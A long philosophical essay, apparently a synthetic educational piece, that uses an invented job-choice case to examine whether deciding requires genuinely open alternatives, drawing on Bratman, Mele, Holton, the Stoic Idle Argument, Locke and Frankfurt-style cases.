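# Deciding and Being Already Decided: Whether a Decision Needs Open Alternatives

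## What "deciding", "open" and "already decided" mean

To decide is to settle what one is going to do. People usually picture this as picking one of several things they could do, which raises an old problem in the philosophy of action about whether a person decides anything if only one of those things was ever going to happen. Philosophers have argued over versions of this problem at least since Alexander of Aphrodisias, a commentator on Aristotle who worked around 200 AD. Some hold that a decision requires alternatives that really are possible. Others think the person need only believe they are possible, or merely not believe they are impossible. Much of the disagreement arises because "decide", "open" and "already decided" each have several meanings.

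In an invented case, Mara has job offers from a hospital and a school, and she must answer by noon. At nine she is torn. At ten she settles on the hospital. At eleven her sister rings, and Mara goes through the pros and cons again for her (the pay, the commute, the night shifts), with no thought of changing her mind. At a quarter to twelve she emails her answer.

### From deliberation to action

At nine Mara is deliberating. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, adopts the philosopher Derk Pereboom's definition of deliberation as "an active mental process whose aim is to figure out what to do" from among mutually incompatible alternatives. The alternatives must be incompatible because if Mara could hold both jobs, she wouldn't need to choose between them. On Pereboom's definition, deliberation can include weighing reasons but doesn't have to.

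At ten Mara makes a decision, which means she ends her uncertainty about what to do by forming an intention. In *Free Will Lexicon*, a glossary for people applying for research grants on free will, Haggard, Mele and colleagues distinguish this practical kind of deciding from deciding that something is true, as when Mara decides that the bus must have broken down. They also point out that much intentional behaviour involves no decision. Someone who unlocks her front door every evening does it intentionally, but she was never uncertain whether to, so she had nothing to decide. "Choice" is a looser word. A hungry person offered her favourite meal or a banana may choose the meal without ever having been in doubt.

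From ten o'clock on, Mara has an intention, which is the state of being settled on taking the hospital job. Unlike a mere preference, an intention lets her look up trains to the hospital and give notice on her flat without starting again from nothing each time the school crosses her mind. This is central to Bratman's theory in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, which holds that people with limited time and a need to coordinate with others form plans, and that prior intentions rationally resist reconsideration. The action comes last, when she sends the email, though Haggard and colleagues count deciding as an action too, one without bodily movement.

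On the phone at eleven, Mara sounds much as she did at nine. She lists the same considerations, perhaps in the same order, but she isn't deliberating about which job to take, because that is no longer a question for her. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, describes a hiker who stops at a fork, decides to go left, and then keeps thinking about what the right-hand path would have offered. Kapitan says the hiker is still reasoning about what to do, but whether to go left is settled. Further thought might unsettle his decision, and then he would be deliberating again.

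In Kapitan's example, Mr. Hawkins decides at ten in the morning to take his son bowling at three, forgets about it, and at two starts wondering whether to play golf. He still has the intention, since a reminder from his secretary would bring it straight back to mind, but he is treating the matter as a question again. So someone should count as "settled" only if she has the intention and no longer treats the matter as a question. Mara meets both conditions at eleven, while Mr. Hawkins at two meets only the first.

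### What shall I do, what should I do, what will I do

At nine Mara could be asking herself any of three questions. "What shall I do?" calls for a decision, "What should I do?" for a judgement about which job is better, and "What will I do?" for a prediction. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, ties practical deliberation to the "shall" question and treats the other two as theoretical, since answering them leaves a person with a belief. People mostly ask what they should do in order to work out what they shall do, so the two questions are easy to confuse. But if Mara concludes at half past nine that nothing favours either job over the other, she has answered the "should" question and still has to choose a job.

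A person can decide without predicting that she will act as she decided, or predict her act before deciding on it. Mara might decide to ring her sister every Sunday from the new flat while suspecting that she'll have stopped by March. In Chevarie-Cossette's example of predicting without deciding, a teacher has told a chess novice to castle. The novice knows that he will castle, but he wants to see why it is a good move before he decides to.

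*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016) discusses accounts that identify a decision with a belief. David Velleman takes it to be a belief about what one will do that makes itself true, while James Joyce and Jenann Ismael take it to be a belief about the decision itself. Fernandes rejects the identification but assumes that a decision implies a belief about what one will do. Mara's Sunday calls look like a counterexample to that assumption, unless we say she has only decided to try.

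### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Haggard and colleagues state it logically, as the claim that the laws, together with a complete description of the universe at any one moment, entail a complete description of it at every other moment. This is stronger than the claim that every event has a cause, because a cause might only make its effect likely. If determinism is true, Mara's choice was predetermined, meaning that earlier facts and the laws had fixed it long before she was born. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, there is no agreement on whether determinism is true, or even on whether anyone could find out.

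Two other ideas get mixed up with determinism. One is fatalism, the thesis that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. A fatalist could tell Mara to stop agonising, because she'll end up at the hospital either way. That advice doesn't follow from determinism. In a deterministic world, her agonising at nine can be part of how she comes to take the hospital job, and if it had gone differently, she might be going to the school instead.

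The other idea is predictability, which is different from determinism. In 1820 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace misleadingly illustrated determinism with an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites mathematical work showing that no intelligence inside a world like ours could do this calculation, so a deterministic future may be one that nobody can foresee. Parts of a world that isn't deterministic could still be highly predictable.

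### Five ways for an alternative to be open

Kapitan's definition of contingency helps clarify what it means to say that both jobs were open to Mara at nine. Something is contingent relative to a set of conditions when neither it nor its opposite follows from that set. Some of the senses of "open" differ only in which conditions are in the set.

The school job is **metaphysically open** to Mara at nine o'clock if the entire history of the world up to then (*H*) and the laws of nature (*L*) together don't entail that she fails to take it. If determinism is true and she takes one of the jobs, only that job is open in this sense.

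An alternative is **epistemically open** to Mara when nothing she is certain of, or treats as settled, rules it out. In a passage Caruso quotes, Pereboom explains that a person treats a proposition as settled when she believes it and disregards any doubt she has left. Requiring her to know it would be too strict. Kapitan observes that he may believe he won't fly to Copenhagen tomorrow without knowing it, since an emergency could always call him there, and that this belief is enough to keep him from deliberating about going.

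Epistemic openness depends on the agent's state of mind, so it may not match the facts. If the school gave the post to somebody else at eight, and its email sits unread in Mara's inbox, the school job is still as epistemically open to her at nine as it was before. But she lacks **leeway**, which Chevarie-Cossette defines as having both the ability and the opportunity to take each of the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the difference between ability and opportunity with two tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball. The other is just as well trained but is miles from any court. Both know how to serve, but only the first has the opportunity. Mara is like the second player, because she has no opportunity to take the job once the post is gone.

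Philosophers have long disputed whether leeway requires metaphysical openness. Compatibilists say that a person in a deterministic world can still have the ability and the opportunity to do what she doesn't do; incompatibilists deny it. So someone can believe in determinism without being a leeway sceptic, someone who believes that nobody ever has leeway. Metaphysical openness also isn't enough for the kind of ability that involves control. If the fall of a die is undetermined, a six is metaphysically open, but the player can't roll one at will.

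Many compatibilists have tried to define ability with an "if". In this **conditional** sense, saying that the school job is open to Mara means that she would take it if she chose it. That can be true in a deterministic world even when the past has ensured that she won't choose it, which is why the idea appeals to compatibilists. The standard objection is a case from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, in which a man is offered a bowl of red sugar balls that remind him of drops of blood. He would have taken one if he had chosen to, but his aversion is so strong that he can't touch them. The conditional is therefore true even though he lacks the ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a converse case, in which a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. She presumably had the ability to sink it, but it's false that she would have sunk it if she had tried, because she did try.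 A defender can answer that the golfer had only the general ability and lacked the specific one on that occasion, but that reply doesn't address Lehrer's case.

Finally, in the plainest sense, a matter is open when the person **hasn't yet settled it**. Mara's choice of job is open in this way at nine and closed at eleven. A matter can be closed in this sense and still be epistemically open. Mara has settled on ringing every Sunday, but she isn't certain she will keep it up.

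### Three ways to have been "already decided"

"It was already decided" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that earlier causes had fixed the choice, that somebody knew in advance what it would be, or that the person had made up her mind.

If determinism is true, then at nine o'clock Mara's choice is predetermined. Perhaps nobody knows how it will turn out, and she hasn't made up her mind, since she is still trying to. People say of such a case that "it was already decided", although nobody had decided it, since the laws of nature and the past don't make decisions.

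Mara's sister has watched her take the steadier option for thirty years, and at nine she is almost certain that Mara will choose the hospital. If her judgment of Mara is that reliable, most people would say that she knew. Her knowledge doesn't make Mara any less torn, and it doesn't require determinism, because a person's character can be a very good guide to what they will do and still leave a small, real chance of a surprise.

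At ten o'clock, in a world where determinism is false, Mara has made up her mind but hasn't told anyone. The matter is decided in the sense that concerns her own mind. But the past and the laws may still leave it possible that she wavers at half past eleven and writes to the school, and nobody else has any idea what she intends. If determinism is true and her sister is on the phone, all three descriptions fit her at eleven. This overlap may be why the phrase so rarely causes trouble in daily life, and why its meaning can change during an argument without anyone noticing.

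### Three claims about what a decision needs

With these senses apart, it's possible to say what the dispute is about. Three claims are in play:

1. A decision needs alternatives that are open.
2. A decision needs a belief that the alternatives are open.
3. A decision needs only the absence of a belief that they are closed.

The first is about Mara's situation and the others are about her mind, and either can change without the other. Until she reads the school's email, she believes she has an alternative that she doesn't have.

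There is a narrower difference between believing that an alternative is open and merely not believing that it is closed. Chevarie-Cossette describes James, who is choosing between two streets on his way to work. James has no belief about whether the streets are clear. He just assumes for practical purposes that they are, and nothing seems wrong with his deliberating. He would fall short if a decision required believing that the alternatives are open, but not if it required only not believing that they are closed. Kapitan notes that the difference is easy to miss in English because "he does not believe it" can mean either that he thinks it false or that he has no opinion.

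The meaning of each claim also depends on the sense of "open". If "open" means "not yet settled in her mind", the claim that a decision needs open alternatives is close to true by definition, since a decision ends the uncertainty. If it means "metaphysically open", the claim implies that nobody in a deterministic world has ever decided anything. Claims about belief have the same ambiguity. *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* describes the view that rational deliberation presupposes a belief in freedom as a rare point of agreement in the free will debate, but philosophers disagree about the content of that belief. Richard Taylor and Carl Ginet take it to be a belief in a freedom that determinism would rule out, while Daniel Dennett and Kapitan require only epistemic openness.

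The word "rational" also limits that formula. Much of the literature asks what it takes to deliberate or decide rationally, so someone might still decide irrationally without meeting the condition. Chevarie-Cossette allows that a very irrational person may sometimes be deliberating badly and sometimes not deliberating at all.

Philosophers test the claim about real alternatives by analysing the act of deciding, and by inventing cases in which someone makes up her mind although, unknown to her, only one outcome was possible. They test the claims about belief by arguing over consistency. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, is also relevant to those claims, because one can ask whether a calculation still assigns a value to an option that the agent is certain she won't take. Experimenters can look for the moment after which further evidence no longer changes a person's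 or an animal's choice. Others study language models, which are programs trained to produce text, and look for a model's answer in its internal activity before it has written out its reasoning. Such measurements can show that a choice was settled, or predictable from outside, earlier than it seemed, but not whether the past and the laws of nature left another outcome possible, because no experimenter can run the same moment twice with every earlier fact unchanged.

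## How making up one's mind differs from having made it up

Thomas Hobbes thought that deliberating ends a kind of freedom. In a passage of *Leviathan* (1651) that the blog Animal Ethics (2008) reprints, he defines deliberation as all the desires, aversions, hopes and fears that someone has about a thing until she either does it or thinks it impossible. He says that it gets its name from "putting an end to the Liberty we had". *Liberty and Leviathan* (2005) explains that he means the liberty of being uncommitted, which a person loses once she has formed a will. The word "deliberate" comes from the Latin *librare*, to weigh, though Hobbes suggested that it meant "de-liberate", to make unfree.

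This liberty doesn't depend on whether the past and the laws of nature left both jobs possible for Mara. Hobbes says that people can deliberate about impossible things as long as they think them possible. But his account doesn't seem to fit the hours after ten o'clock. He defines the will as the last appetite or aversion before the action, and he says deliberation continues until the thing is done. Mara settles on the hospital at ten and sends her email at a quarter to twelve, so by his definition she is either still deliberating while she talks to her sister or has no will in the matter until she sits down to write. Neither seems right. His account lacks a state that begins at ten and lasts, which later philosophers call an intention.

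### Forming an intention

Mele (2003), in *Deciding*, defends the view that deciding is a momentary mental action of forming an intention. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, quotes a passage in which Mele adds that the deliberation before a decision is not part of it, and that the intention arises in the act of deciding, not after it. On this view, Mara's decision takes only a moment, even though she spends an hour deliberating beforehand.

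If Mara already has the intention when she decides at ten, she seems to be too late to form it. If she doesn't, her act can at best cause an intention that comes later. The philosopher Matthew Boyle poses this dilemma about judging and believing, and Jenkins (2018), in *The Role of Judgment in Doxastic Agency*, answers it with the example of a boss who fires an employee just by saying "You're fired". The employee is jobless when the boss says it, but he isn't *already* jobless, because that would mean he had lost the job earlier. The answer works just as well for intentions. Mara has the intention at ten, but she doesn't *already* have it until later.

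Mele distinguishes actively forming an intention from passively acquiring one. A woman who unlocks her front door every evening acquires the intention to unlock it without doing anything to form it. If she heard voices inside one night, she might stop and have to decide whether to unlock the door.

The voices make Mara feel unsettled, which is more than lacking an intention. If she has never thought about learning Finnish, she has no intention either way, but she isn't unsettled about it. She is unsettled about the jobs because she is committed to taking one and the question of which one has come up.

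If a decision has to end this unsettledness, someone who is settled can't decide the same matter again until she becomes unsettled about it. Suppose that determinism is false, and that at 11:44 Mara is still settled on the hospital. A minute later, without her having had any doubt, an intention to take the school job replaces her earlier one. She has changed her mind in a sense, but it's hard to call this a decision. Someone who believes in undetermined free decisions might insist that Mara decided on the spot, but then it's unclear how deciding to switch differs from having one's intention switch by itself. The past and the laws of nature left the school job possible, but that wasn't enough to make the switch a decision.

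### Whether deciding is something a person does

Some philosophers doubt that anyone does anything at the moment of decision. Galen Strawson, whom Shepherd quotes, thinks that most decisions are "just reflex", though of a distinctively rational kind. Shepherd disagrees, but he thinks a real problem motivates this view.

Shepherd illustrates it with the basketball player Magic Johnson, who had an open shot near the end of a 1987 finals game. Johnson decided not to take it because he was a bit too far from the basket and there were six seconds left. Four seconds later, much closer in, he took a hook shot. His intention to make the hook shot guided his movements as he took it. But an intention to decide against shooting can hardly have guided his earlier decision, since someone with that intention would have no reason not to form the simpler intention to hold the ball. At most he intended to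 decide what to do, and that intention doesn't favour either answer. Shepherd borrows an image for this from Jenann Ismael, of someone trying to follow the path that her own footsteps are making in the sand.

A desire to do whatever is best doesn't help much, because it leaves open what is best. Shepherd's solution is to compare deliberating to a skill like dancing. A dancer swivels her hips at a certain moment without having planned to, yet she does it intentionally. She intends to dance, she is attending to the music and the people around her, and she knows how to make the move. A deliberator also has a stock of moves, such as imagining, comparing and forming an intention. She forms an intention when she attends to one of her possible plans and recognises that settling on it would be appropriate. Her decision takes its content from that plan.

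This explains how Mara can decide on the hospital without first intending to decide on it. It's less clear that it gives her control over which job she settles on, because she doesn't seem to control which plan strikes her as fit to adopt. She plainly does control which considerations she looks at, how long she keeps searching, and whether she checks for anything she has forgotten.

Shepherd also accepts that an intention that arises without deliberation isn't something the person did, although he says the deliberation can be as brief as noticing that two options are about equally good. When someone judges that one option is best and isn't drawn to another, the intention may follow without any further step. If that's what happened to Mara at ten, she made up her mind without performing Mele's mental action. Most people would still say she decided, and she is just as settled afterwards.

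### Choosing without knowing what is best

The philosopher Richard Holton has a theory about why people need to choose at all. He builds it in *The Act of Choice* around three features:

1. Choice is an action.
2. A person's prior beliefs and desires don't determine her choice.
3. Once the question of what to do has arisen, choosing is typically both necessary and sufficient for moving to action.

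The third feature means that Mara's beliefs and desires at nine o'clock aren't enough to get the email sent. She also has to choose, and once she has chosen she will normally send it. Holton (2009), in the MIT course handout *Free Will V*, says that the question of what to do usually doesn't arise with habitual actions, so they aren't the exception they appear to be. He allows that an automatic action can override a choice, as when someone sets out for the dentist and finds she has driven to work.

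Many theories of action leave no room for a separate act of choosing. Holton quotes Hobbes's comparison of a man to a scale, with the considerations for and against as the weights. Other philosophers hold that a person first judges which action is best and then forms the intention to do it. If the intention follows automatically from the judgement, no separate choice is needed. If it doesn't, choice looks like a liability, because it adds only a chance to go against one's own judgement.

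Holton answers that people often can't reach the judgement, because comparing options fully is hard work and time runs out. Mara may think one of the jobs must be better but be unable to tell which by noon. Believing that a job is good enough makes it eligible, but more than one job can be good enough. Holton also considers whether treating choice as an act leads to a regress, in which Mara must choose to choose, then choose to do that, and so on. It doesn't, because not every act requires a choice.

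The second feature doesn't imply open alternatives, because it denies only that beliefs and desires determine the choice. Something else might determine it, which is why Holton says that all three features are compatible with determinism. Ginet, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, a review of Holton's book of that name, thinks that the book still reads too much into the experience of choosing. People notice that they choose differently on different occasions when their conscious beliefs, desires and intentions are the same. Holton takes this as evidence that they could have acted differently given those states. Ginet points out that something else may have determined the choice on any one occasion, and an incompatibilist will then say that the person couldn't have chosen otherwise. He compares this to watching a balloon drift and getting the impression that nothing is moving it. *Thinking reasonably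 about indeterministic choice beliefs* classes Holton's account as "debunking", meaning that it explains why so many people believe in undetermined choice without giving any reason to think they are right.

Even the narrower claim about beliefs and desires is open to doubt, because people have beliefs they aren't aware of. In an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They favoured the pair on the right by almost four to one, and when asked why, none of them mentioned its position. Holton thinks it more plausible that they tended to choose the item on the right and then inferred from their choice that it must be the best. But the experimenters had asked for a judgement of quality, so the shoppers may just as well have tended to judge the item on the right to be the best, without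 choosing it first.

Holton's better examples are experienced firefighters and neonatal nurses, who often make good choices without knowing how. He concedes that some of them may have unconsciously believed all along that the option they took was best. Others, he thinks, had only an unconscious leaning, too cut off from their other beliefs to count as a belief until they chose. He also gives up the idea that choice strictly comes before judgement. An option appeals to someone, she imagines acting on it, her judgement shifts, and the shift strengthens or weakens the option's appeal. So the second feature holds most securely for conscious beliefs and desires, and it may fail if unconscious ones are included.

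### Picking a tin and choosing a job

If people choose without judging what is best, it may look as though they are just picking. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew the distinction in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). A shopper facing identical tins of tomatoes has a reason to take a tin but no reason to prefer any one of them, so she picks. If she takes tomatoes instead of beans because she is making a sauce, she chooses. Holton says that people merely pick when they know their process is effectively random. A firefighter who chooses doesn't know whether his process is random, and it often isn't.

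One objection to this account is that it describes choosing as feeling more arbitrary than it does. Suppose a firefighter at what looks like a harmless fire has a strong sense that he must get out. He leaves, and minutes later the building collapses. He can't explain the feeling, but he is well aware of it and acts on it, unlike someone taking a tin off a shelf. Choosing between jobs is also hard in a way that picking a tin isn't. If the options really seemed equal to Mara, she could toss a coin. The critic concludes that the active part of choosing is managing one's own thinking: concentrating on the problem, holding back a hasty answer, and not reconsidering when further thought wouldn't help.

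This is a good description of Mara's hour from nine to ten. It's only partly fair as an objection to Holton, because he denies that choosing is picking. It also leaves out part of his third feature, since Mara could manage her thinking perfectly until noon and still not have taken a job.

How a person made up her mind also makes little difference to her state afterwards. If Mara had tossed a coin at ten and settled on the hospital because it came up heads, she would have decided without any reason to prefer it. She would still be settled on it and could start looking up trains.

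### What a settled intention does

In Bratman's theory, having an intention changes how a person thinks from then on, partly because intentions resist reconsideration. According to Ginet, Bratman holds that whether someone was rational to reconsider, or not to, depends on whether she was acting on habits that are generally reasonable to have. Mara therefore doesn't have to work out each time whether it's worth thinking again. If she has sensible habits, she will leave the matter closed when her sister only repeats the old pros and cons, but reopen it if her sister has heard that the hospital is closing the ward.

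People do reopen questions too easily. In *Bibliography*, an annotated list of his own writings, Holton describes weakness of will as being too ready to revise one's intentions, not as acting against one's better judgement. A person can do the first without the second, because temptation tends to change what she thinks is best. Someone who has resolved to get up at six may sincerely believe at six that she needs the sleep.

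An intention also rules out plans that conflict with it. Once Mara intends to work at the hospital, she can't consistently plan to rent a flat that would be useful only if she worked at the school. Backup plans complicate this. Ginet discusses Holton's example of a man who means to return his library books on the way home but takes his laptop so that he can renew them online if he forgets. Holton says the man partially intends to do each. Ginet sees no need for partial intentions, because the man could fully intend to return the books if he remembers and to renew them if he doesn't. Either way, he isn't torn between the two, and Mara isn't undecided just because she keeps the school's phone number in case the hospital withdraws its offer.

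Third, an intention leads a person to think about means, as when Mara works out how to get to the hospital and when to give notice on her flat.

These effects might be very useful, but people can't form intentions just because having them would be useful. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, someone will receive a huge reward on Tuesday if on Monday she forms the intention to drink a toxin on Wednesday. By Wednesday she would already have the money, so she would have no reason to drink. As Ginet reports, Bratman argues that she can't rationally form the intention, because she expects that on Wednesday she ought to revise it. To make up her mind to drink, she would have to answer the question of whether to drink, and Tuesday's reward would give her no reason to drink on Wednesday.

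Boyle thinks that philosophers put too much weight on the moment when someone answers such a question. In *‘Making up Your Mind’ and the Activity of Reason*, he argues against the view that people exercise control over their beliefs only when they deliberate and reach a judgement. He holds that a rational creature's beliefs are themselves acts of reason. Believing is a "present and persisting act", in a phrase that Koziolek quotes in *Belief as an Act of Reason*. If intentions are like this too, Mara is exercising her power to make up her mind at eleven just as much as she was at ten.

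Koziolek thinks part of Boyle's case rests on an ambiguity. A belief can be an exercise of someone's rational capacities without being an event or an activity she is engaged in. That seems right for intentions as well. At eleven the hospital is still Mara's answer, and she would have reason to give it up if she came to think it was wrong, but she isn't working the answer out again.

Boyle's argument is also about belief, and making up one's mind is more plausibly a distinct event when it means deciding what to do. Ziff (2024) proposes that people commit themselves to some beliefs by reasoning consciously, but denies that they decide what to believe. A shopper can pick one of two equally good tins, but nobody can simply pick a side and believe it when the evidence for and against a claim is evenly balanced.

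### Deciding, rehearsing, justifying and reopening

Mara may say the same things about pay and night shifts whether or not she has made up her mind. Better evidence is what she is trying to do by going through the reasons, whether she is relying on an answer in her other plans, and how she would respond to a strong new reason.

| What she is doing | Aim of the thinking | Reliance on an answer | Effect of a strong new reason |
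|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | To settle which job to take | None, or she plans for both | It helps to settle the matter |
| Rehearsing | To remember or share her reasons | She plans around the hospital | It may lead her to reopen the question |
| Justifying afterwards | To explain or defend her choice | She plans around the hospital, or has already acted | She adds it to her case or explains it away |
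| Reopening | To settle whether to keep to her choice | She stops relying on it | It may change her choice |

None of these marks is conclusive. A person who is still torn may book a refundable ticket, and someone who has made up her mind may be too lazy to plan anything. But together the marks usually make it clear whether a person has decided.

At nine, Mara is still deciding between two jobs. She has the train times for both open on her screen, and an extra hour on one of the commutes could sway her. By twenty past ten, she has closed the train times for the school job and cancelled a viewing of a flat near the school. These actions are better evidence that she has made up her mind than any feeling of relief she had at ten.

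When her sister rings at eleven, Mara is rehearsing. But suppose her sister says that the school has just raised its offer by a third. If Mara asks for a few minutes, she has reopened the question, and if she then settles on the hospital again, she has made a second decision. She is justifying if she answers at once that she was never interested in the money, although she spent half the hour before ten thinking about it.

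If she hasn't reopened the question, she carries out her decision by sending the email at a quarter to twelve and doesn't need to make another. That evening she tells a friend that she chose the hospital for its training scheme. She may be sincere, and the scheme may be an excellent reason to work there, but it can't be what moved her at ten, because she first read about it at two in the afternoon.

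All of these marks would still apply if determinism were true. Mara would still be torn at nine and looking up trains at twenty past ten, and new information would still affect her differently at the two times. So the difference between making up one's mind and having made it up doesn't depend on whether the other job was metaphysically open. Someone who thinks a decision needs metaphysically open alternatives has to base that requirement on something other than this difference.

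### When it happened

The story stipulates that Mara made up her mind at ten. With a real person, someone would have to find out when it happened, because analysing the concept can establish what it is to be settled but not when a particular person became settled.

Mara's own report may not settle when she decided. On Mele's account of conscious deciding, which Shepherd discusses in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, she is aware of her decision from the instant it begins. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that nobody ever decides consciously in this way. He thinks that people have no direct access to events such as forming a belief or an intention, and that they interpret themselves much as they interpret others, with the extra help of their own inner speech and mental images. If he is right, then when Mara says to herself at ten "I'll take the hospital", she may be interpreting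 something that was settled at twenty to ten.

Shepherd replies that the evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The stockings experiment suggests that people can be wrong about what influenced a judgement, but they could still be right that they made a decision. He imagines a father who gives the last ice cream sandwich to his daughter because he pictures how happy she will be. The father doesn't realise that he favours her, and afterwards he says that she deserved it most. He is wrong about why he did it, yet he did consciously decide to give it to her. Shepherd claims only that Carruthers hasn't ruled out conscious decisions, which leaves open whether people ever make them.

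If appeal and judgement strengthen each other gradually, as Holton suggests, there may be no exact time when the choice was made. Where there is a definite moment, finding it takes evidence from behaviour or brain recordings. An experimenter would have to identify when Mara stopped being unsettled, which could be well after she began to lean towards the hospital.

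## Deciding when only one outcome was possible

The claim that a decision needs open alternatives has ancient roots in the thought that deliberating would otherwise be pointless. In *De Interpretatione 9*, Aristotle asks what follows if every statement about the future is already true or false. Suppose one person said ten thousand years ago that there would be a sea battle tomorrow, and another denied it. Then one of them was right, and what someone has truly said will happen can't fail to happen. So everything happens of necessity, and there would be "no need to deliberate or to take trouble". Aristotle finds this absurd, because we can see that deliberation and action bring things about. He concludes that a sea battle must either take place tomorrow or not, but that neither outcome is necessary and neither statement is already true.

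His argument is about truth, not causes. If it was true a century ago that Mara would take the hospital job, it may have been true only because she was going to take it. Determinism is a more serious threat because, if it is true, earlier events and the laws of nature fixed her choice.

### The Idle Argument

The Stoics believed in determinism, which they called fate, and their critics tried to show that it would make all effort useless. Cicero reports the attempt in sections 28 and 29 of *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum prints in Latin and English. Philosophers called it the Idle Argument:

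1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that it is often false to say a fated event will happen "whether or not" something else does. He allowed that if Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. But if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent, since nobody can wrestle alone. A patient's recovery may likewise be fated together with his calling the doctor.

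This reply doesn't need an example as strong as the wrestling one. Hildebrandt (2022) points out in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* that patients sometimes recover without a doctor. She takes Chrysippus to mean that an outcome is fated along with all the causal factors that necessitate it. If this patient recovers because a doctor treated him, his phone call mattered, even if another patient would have recovered without a doctor.

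Alexander of Aphrodisias applied the argument to deliberation. In chapter 11 of *On Fate*, in a passage Hildebrandt quotes, he says that if earlier causes fix what people do, then after deliberating they must do what they would have done without deliberating. Determinism doesn't imply that. Without her hour of thought, Mara might have accepted whichever job paid more.

So an outcome can be inevitable without making deliberation pointless. If the school filled its post at eight, Mara won't work there whatever she decides. If the post is still open and determinism is true, she won't work there either, but because she decides on the hospital. If she had decided on the school, she would have gone there.

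Cicero also reports a better argument, from the sceptic Carneades. He said that if everything has antecedent causes, then necessity brings everything about and nothing is in our power. But some things are in our power, so not everything happens by fate. This argument doesn't assume that effort is useless, so Chrysippus's point about doctors doesn't answer it.

Chrysippus had another reply to arguments of this kind. Someone who pushes a cylinder starts it moving but doesn't give it its capacity to roll. He thought something outside a person can likewise prompt her to assent, but her assent also comes from her own nature and remains in her power. Alexander used the same image against the Stoics. He thought people in a deterministic world would be like a cylinder on a slope, which can't do anything but roll down. Chrysippus can explain how Mara's decision comes from her, but he still has to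 show that it can be a decision if she couldn't have made a different one.

### Locke's locked room

In the chapter on power in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (Book II, Chapter XXI), Locke imagines a man who is carried into a room while fast asleep and locked in with somebody he has been longing to see. He wakes up, is delighted by the company, and stays willingly. Locke thinks nobody will doubt that the man stays voluntarily, although he isn't at liberty to leave.

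The man in the room doesn't know that he is locked in, so his case can test whether he needs a real alternative without also testing whether he needs to believe in one. Peter van Inwagen's room with two doors raises that second question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom*, there is no good reason to suppose that the paralysed man in another of Locke's examples, who prefers to sit still, knows about his condition either.

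Locke doesn't say that the man in the locked room decides to stay, and if the man was never in doubt, he makes no decision. But suppose he remembers a dinner appointment, weighs it against the company and settles on staying. He still decides to stay, even though the door is locked. So a person can decide to do something that she couldn't have avoided doing.

However, he could still have decided to leave, in which case he would have got up, tried the handle and found the door locked. Lecture notes on Frankfurt from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the possibility that what matters in such a case is whether the person could have tried to do otherwise. Someone who thinks that decisions need open alternatives can therefore accept everything Locke says about the room, because on her view only the decision to stay had to be avoidable.

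Locke thought it absurd to ask whether a man is at liberty to will whichever of two things he pleases, since each act of will would need an earlier one to determine it, and so on forever. But this is a problem only if the freedom to will something has to come from an earlier act of will, and an undetermined decision wouldn't need one.

### Frankfurt's intervener

To rule out the other decision, something has to interfere with the man's mind, not just the door. Frankfurt (1969) invented a case that does this in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, to argue against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

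He starts with a man who decides to do something and then receives a terrible threat ordering him to do exactly that. The man would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his earlier decision instead. An opponent can say that he could still have defied the threat and taken the punishment. So Frankfurt changes the case:

1. Black wants Jones to choose A over B, but he would rather not show his hand.
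2. Jones has often faced this choice. His face has always twitched when he was about to decide on A, and never when he was about to decide on B.
3. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and watches for the twitch.
4. If he sees that Jones is going to decide on B, Black will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make sure that he decides on A and does it.
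5. Jones twitches and decides on A for his own reasons. Black does nothing.

Frankfurt deliberately leaves Black's method open. Readers can suppose that Black is ready to do whatever they think it would take to make Jones unable to do otherwise.

Jones couldn't have ended up deciding on B. Frankfurt argues that he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because everything happened just as it would have if Black hadn't been there. The same reasoning applies to whether Jones decided. He was uncertain what to do, and he settled the matter by forming an intention for his own reasons. If that would count as a decision in Black's absence, it's hard to see why it wouldn't count when Black is present but doesn't intervene.

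Uzquiano, in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, describes a common response, which philosophers call the "flicker of freedom". Black relies on an early sign of what Jones will decide, such as a twitch, and Jones could have given a different sign, so he did have an alternative. But this is a weak alternative, because Jones doesn't twitch on purpose. The claim was also that he has to be able to decide on B, and being able not to twitch doesn't give him that ability.

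### The dilemma about the sign

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet raised a more serious objection, Kane first in 1985 and the other two in the mid-1990s. They asked how the sign is connected to the decision.

If the twitch determines that Jones will decide on A, someone who thinks that people aren't responsible for what earlier events determined them to do will deny that Jones is responsible. Frankfurt can't assume that she's wrong, because that is part of what the case was supposed to show.

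If the twitch only makes it very likely that Jones will decide on A, he can twitch and still decide on B. Black has seen the twitch and has no reason to step in, so Jones has a real alternative. Waiting for the decision itself wouldn't help Black, because he couldn't prevent it by then.

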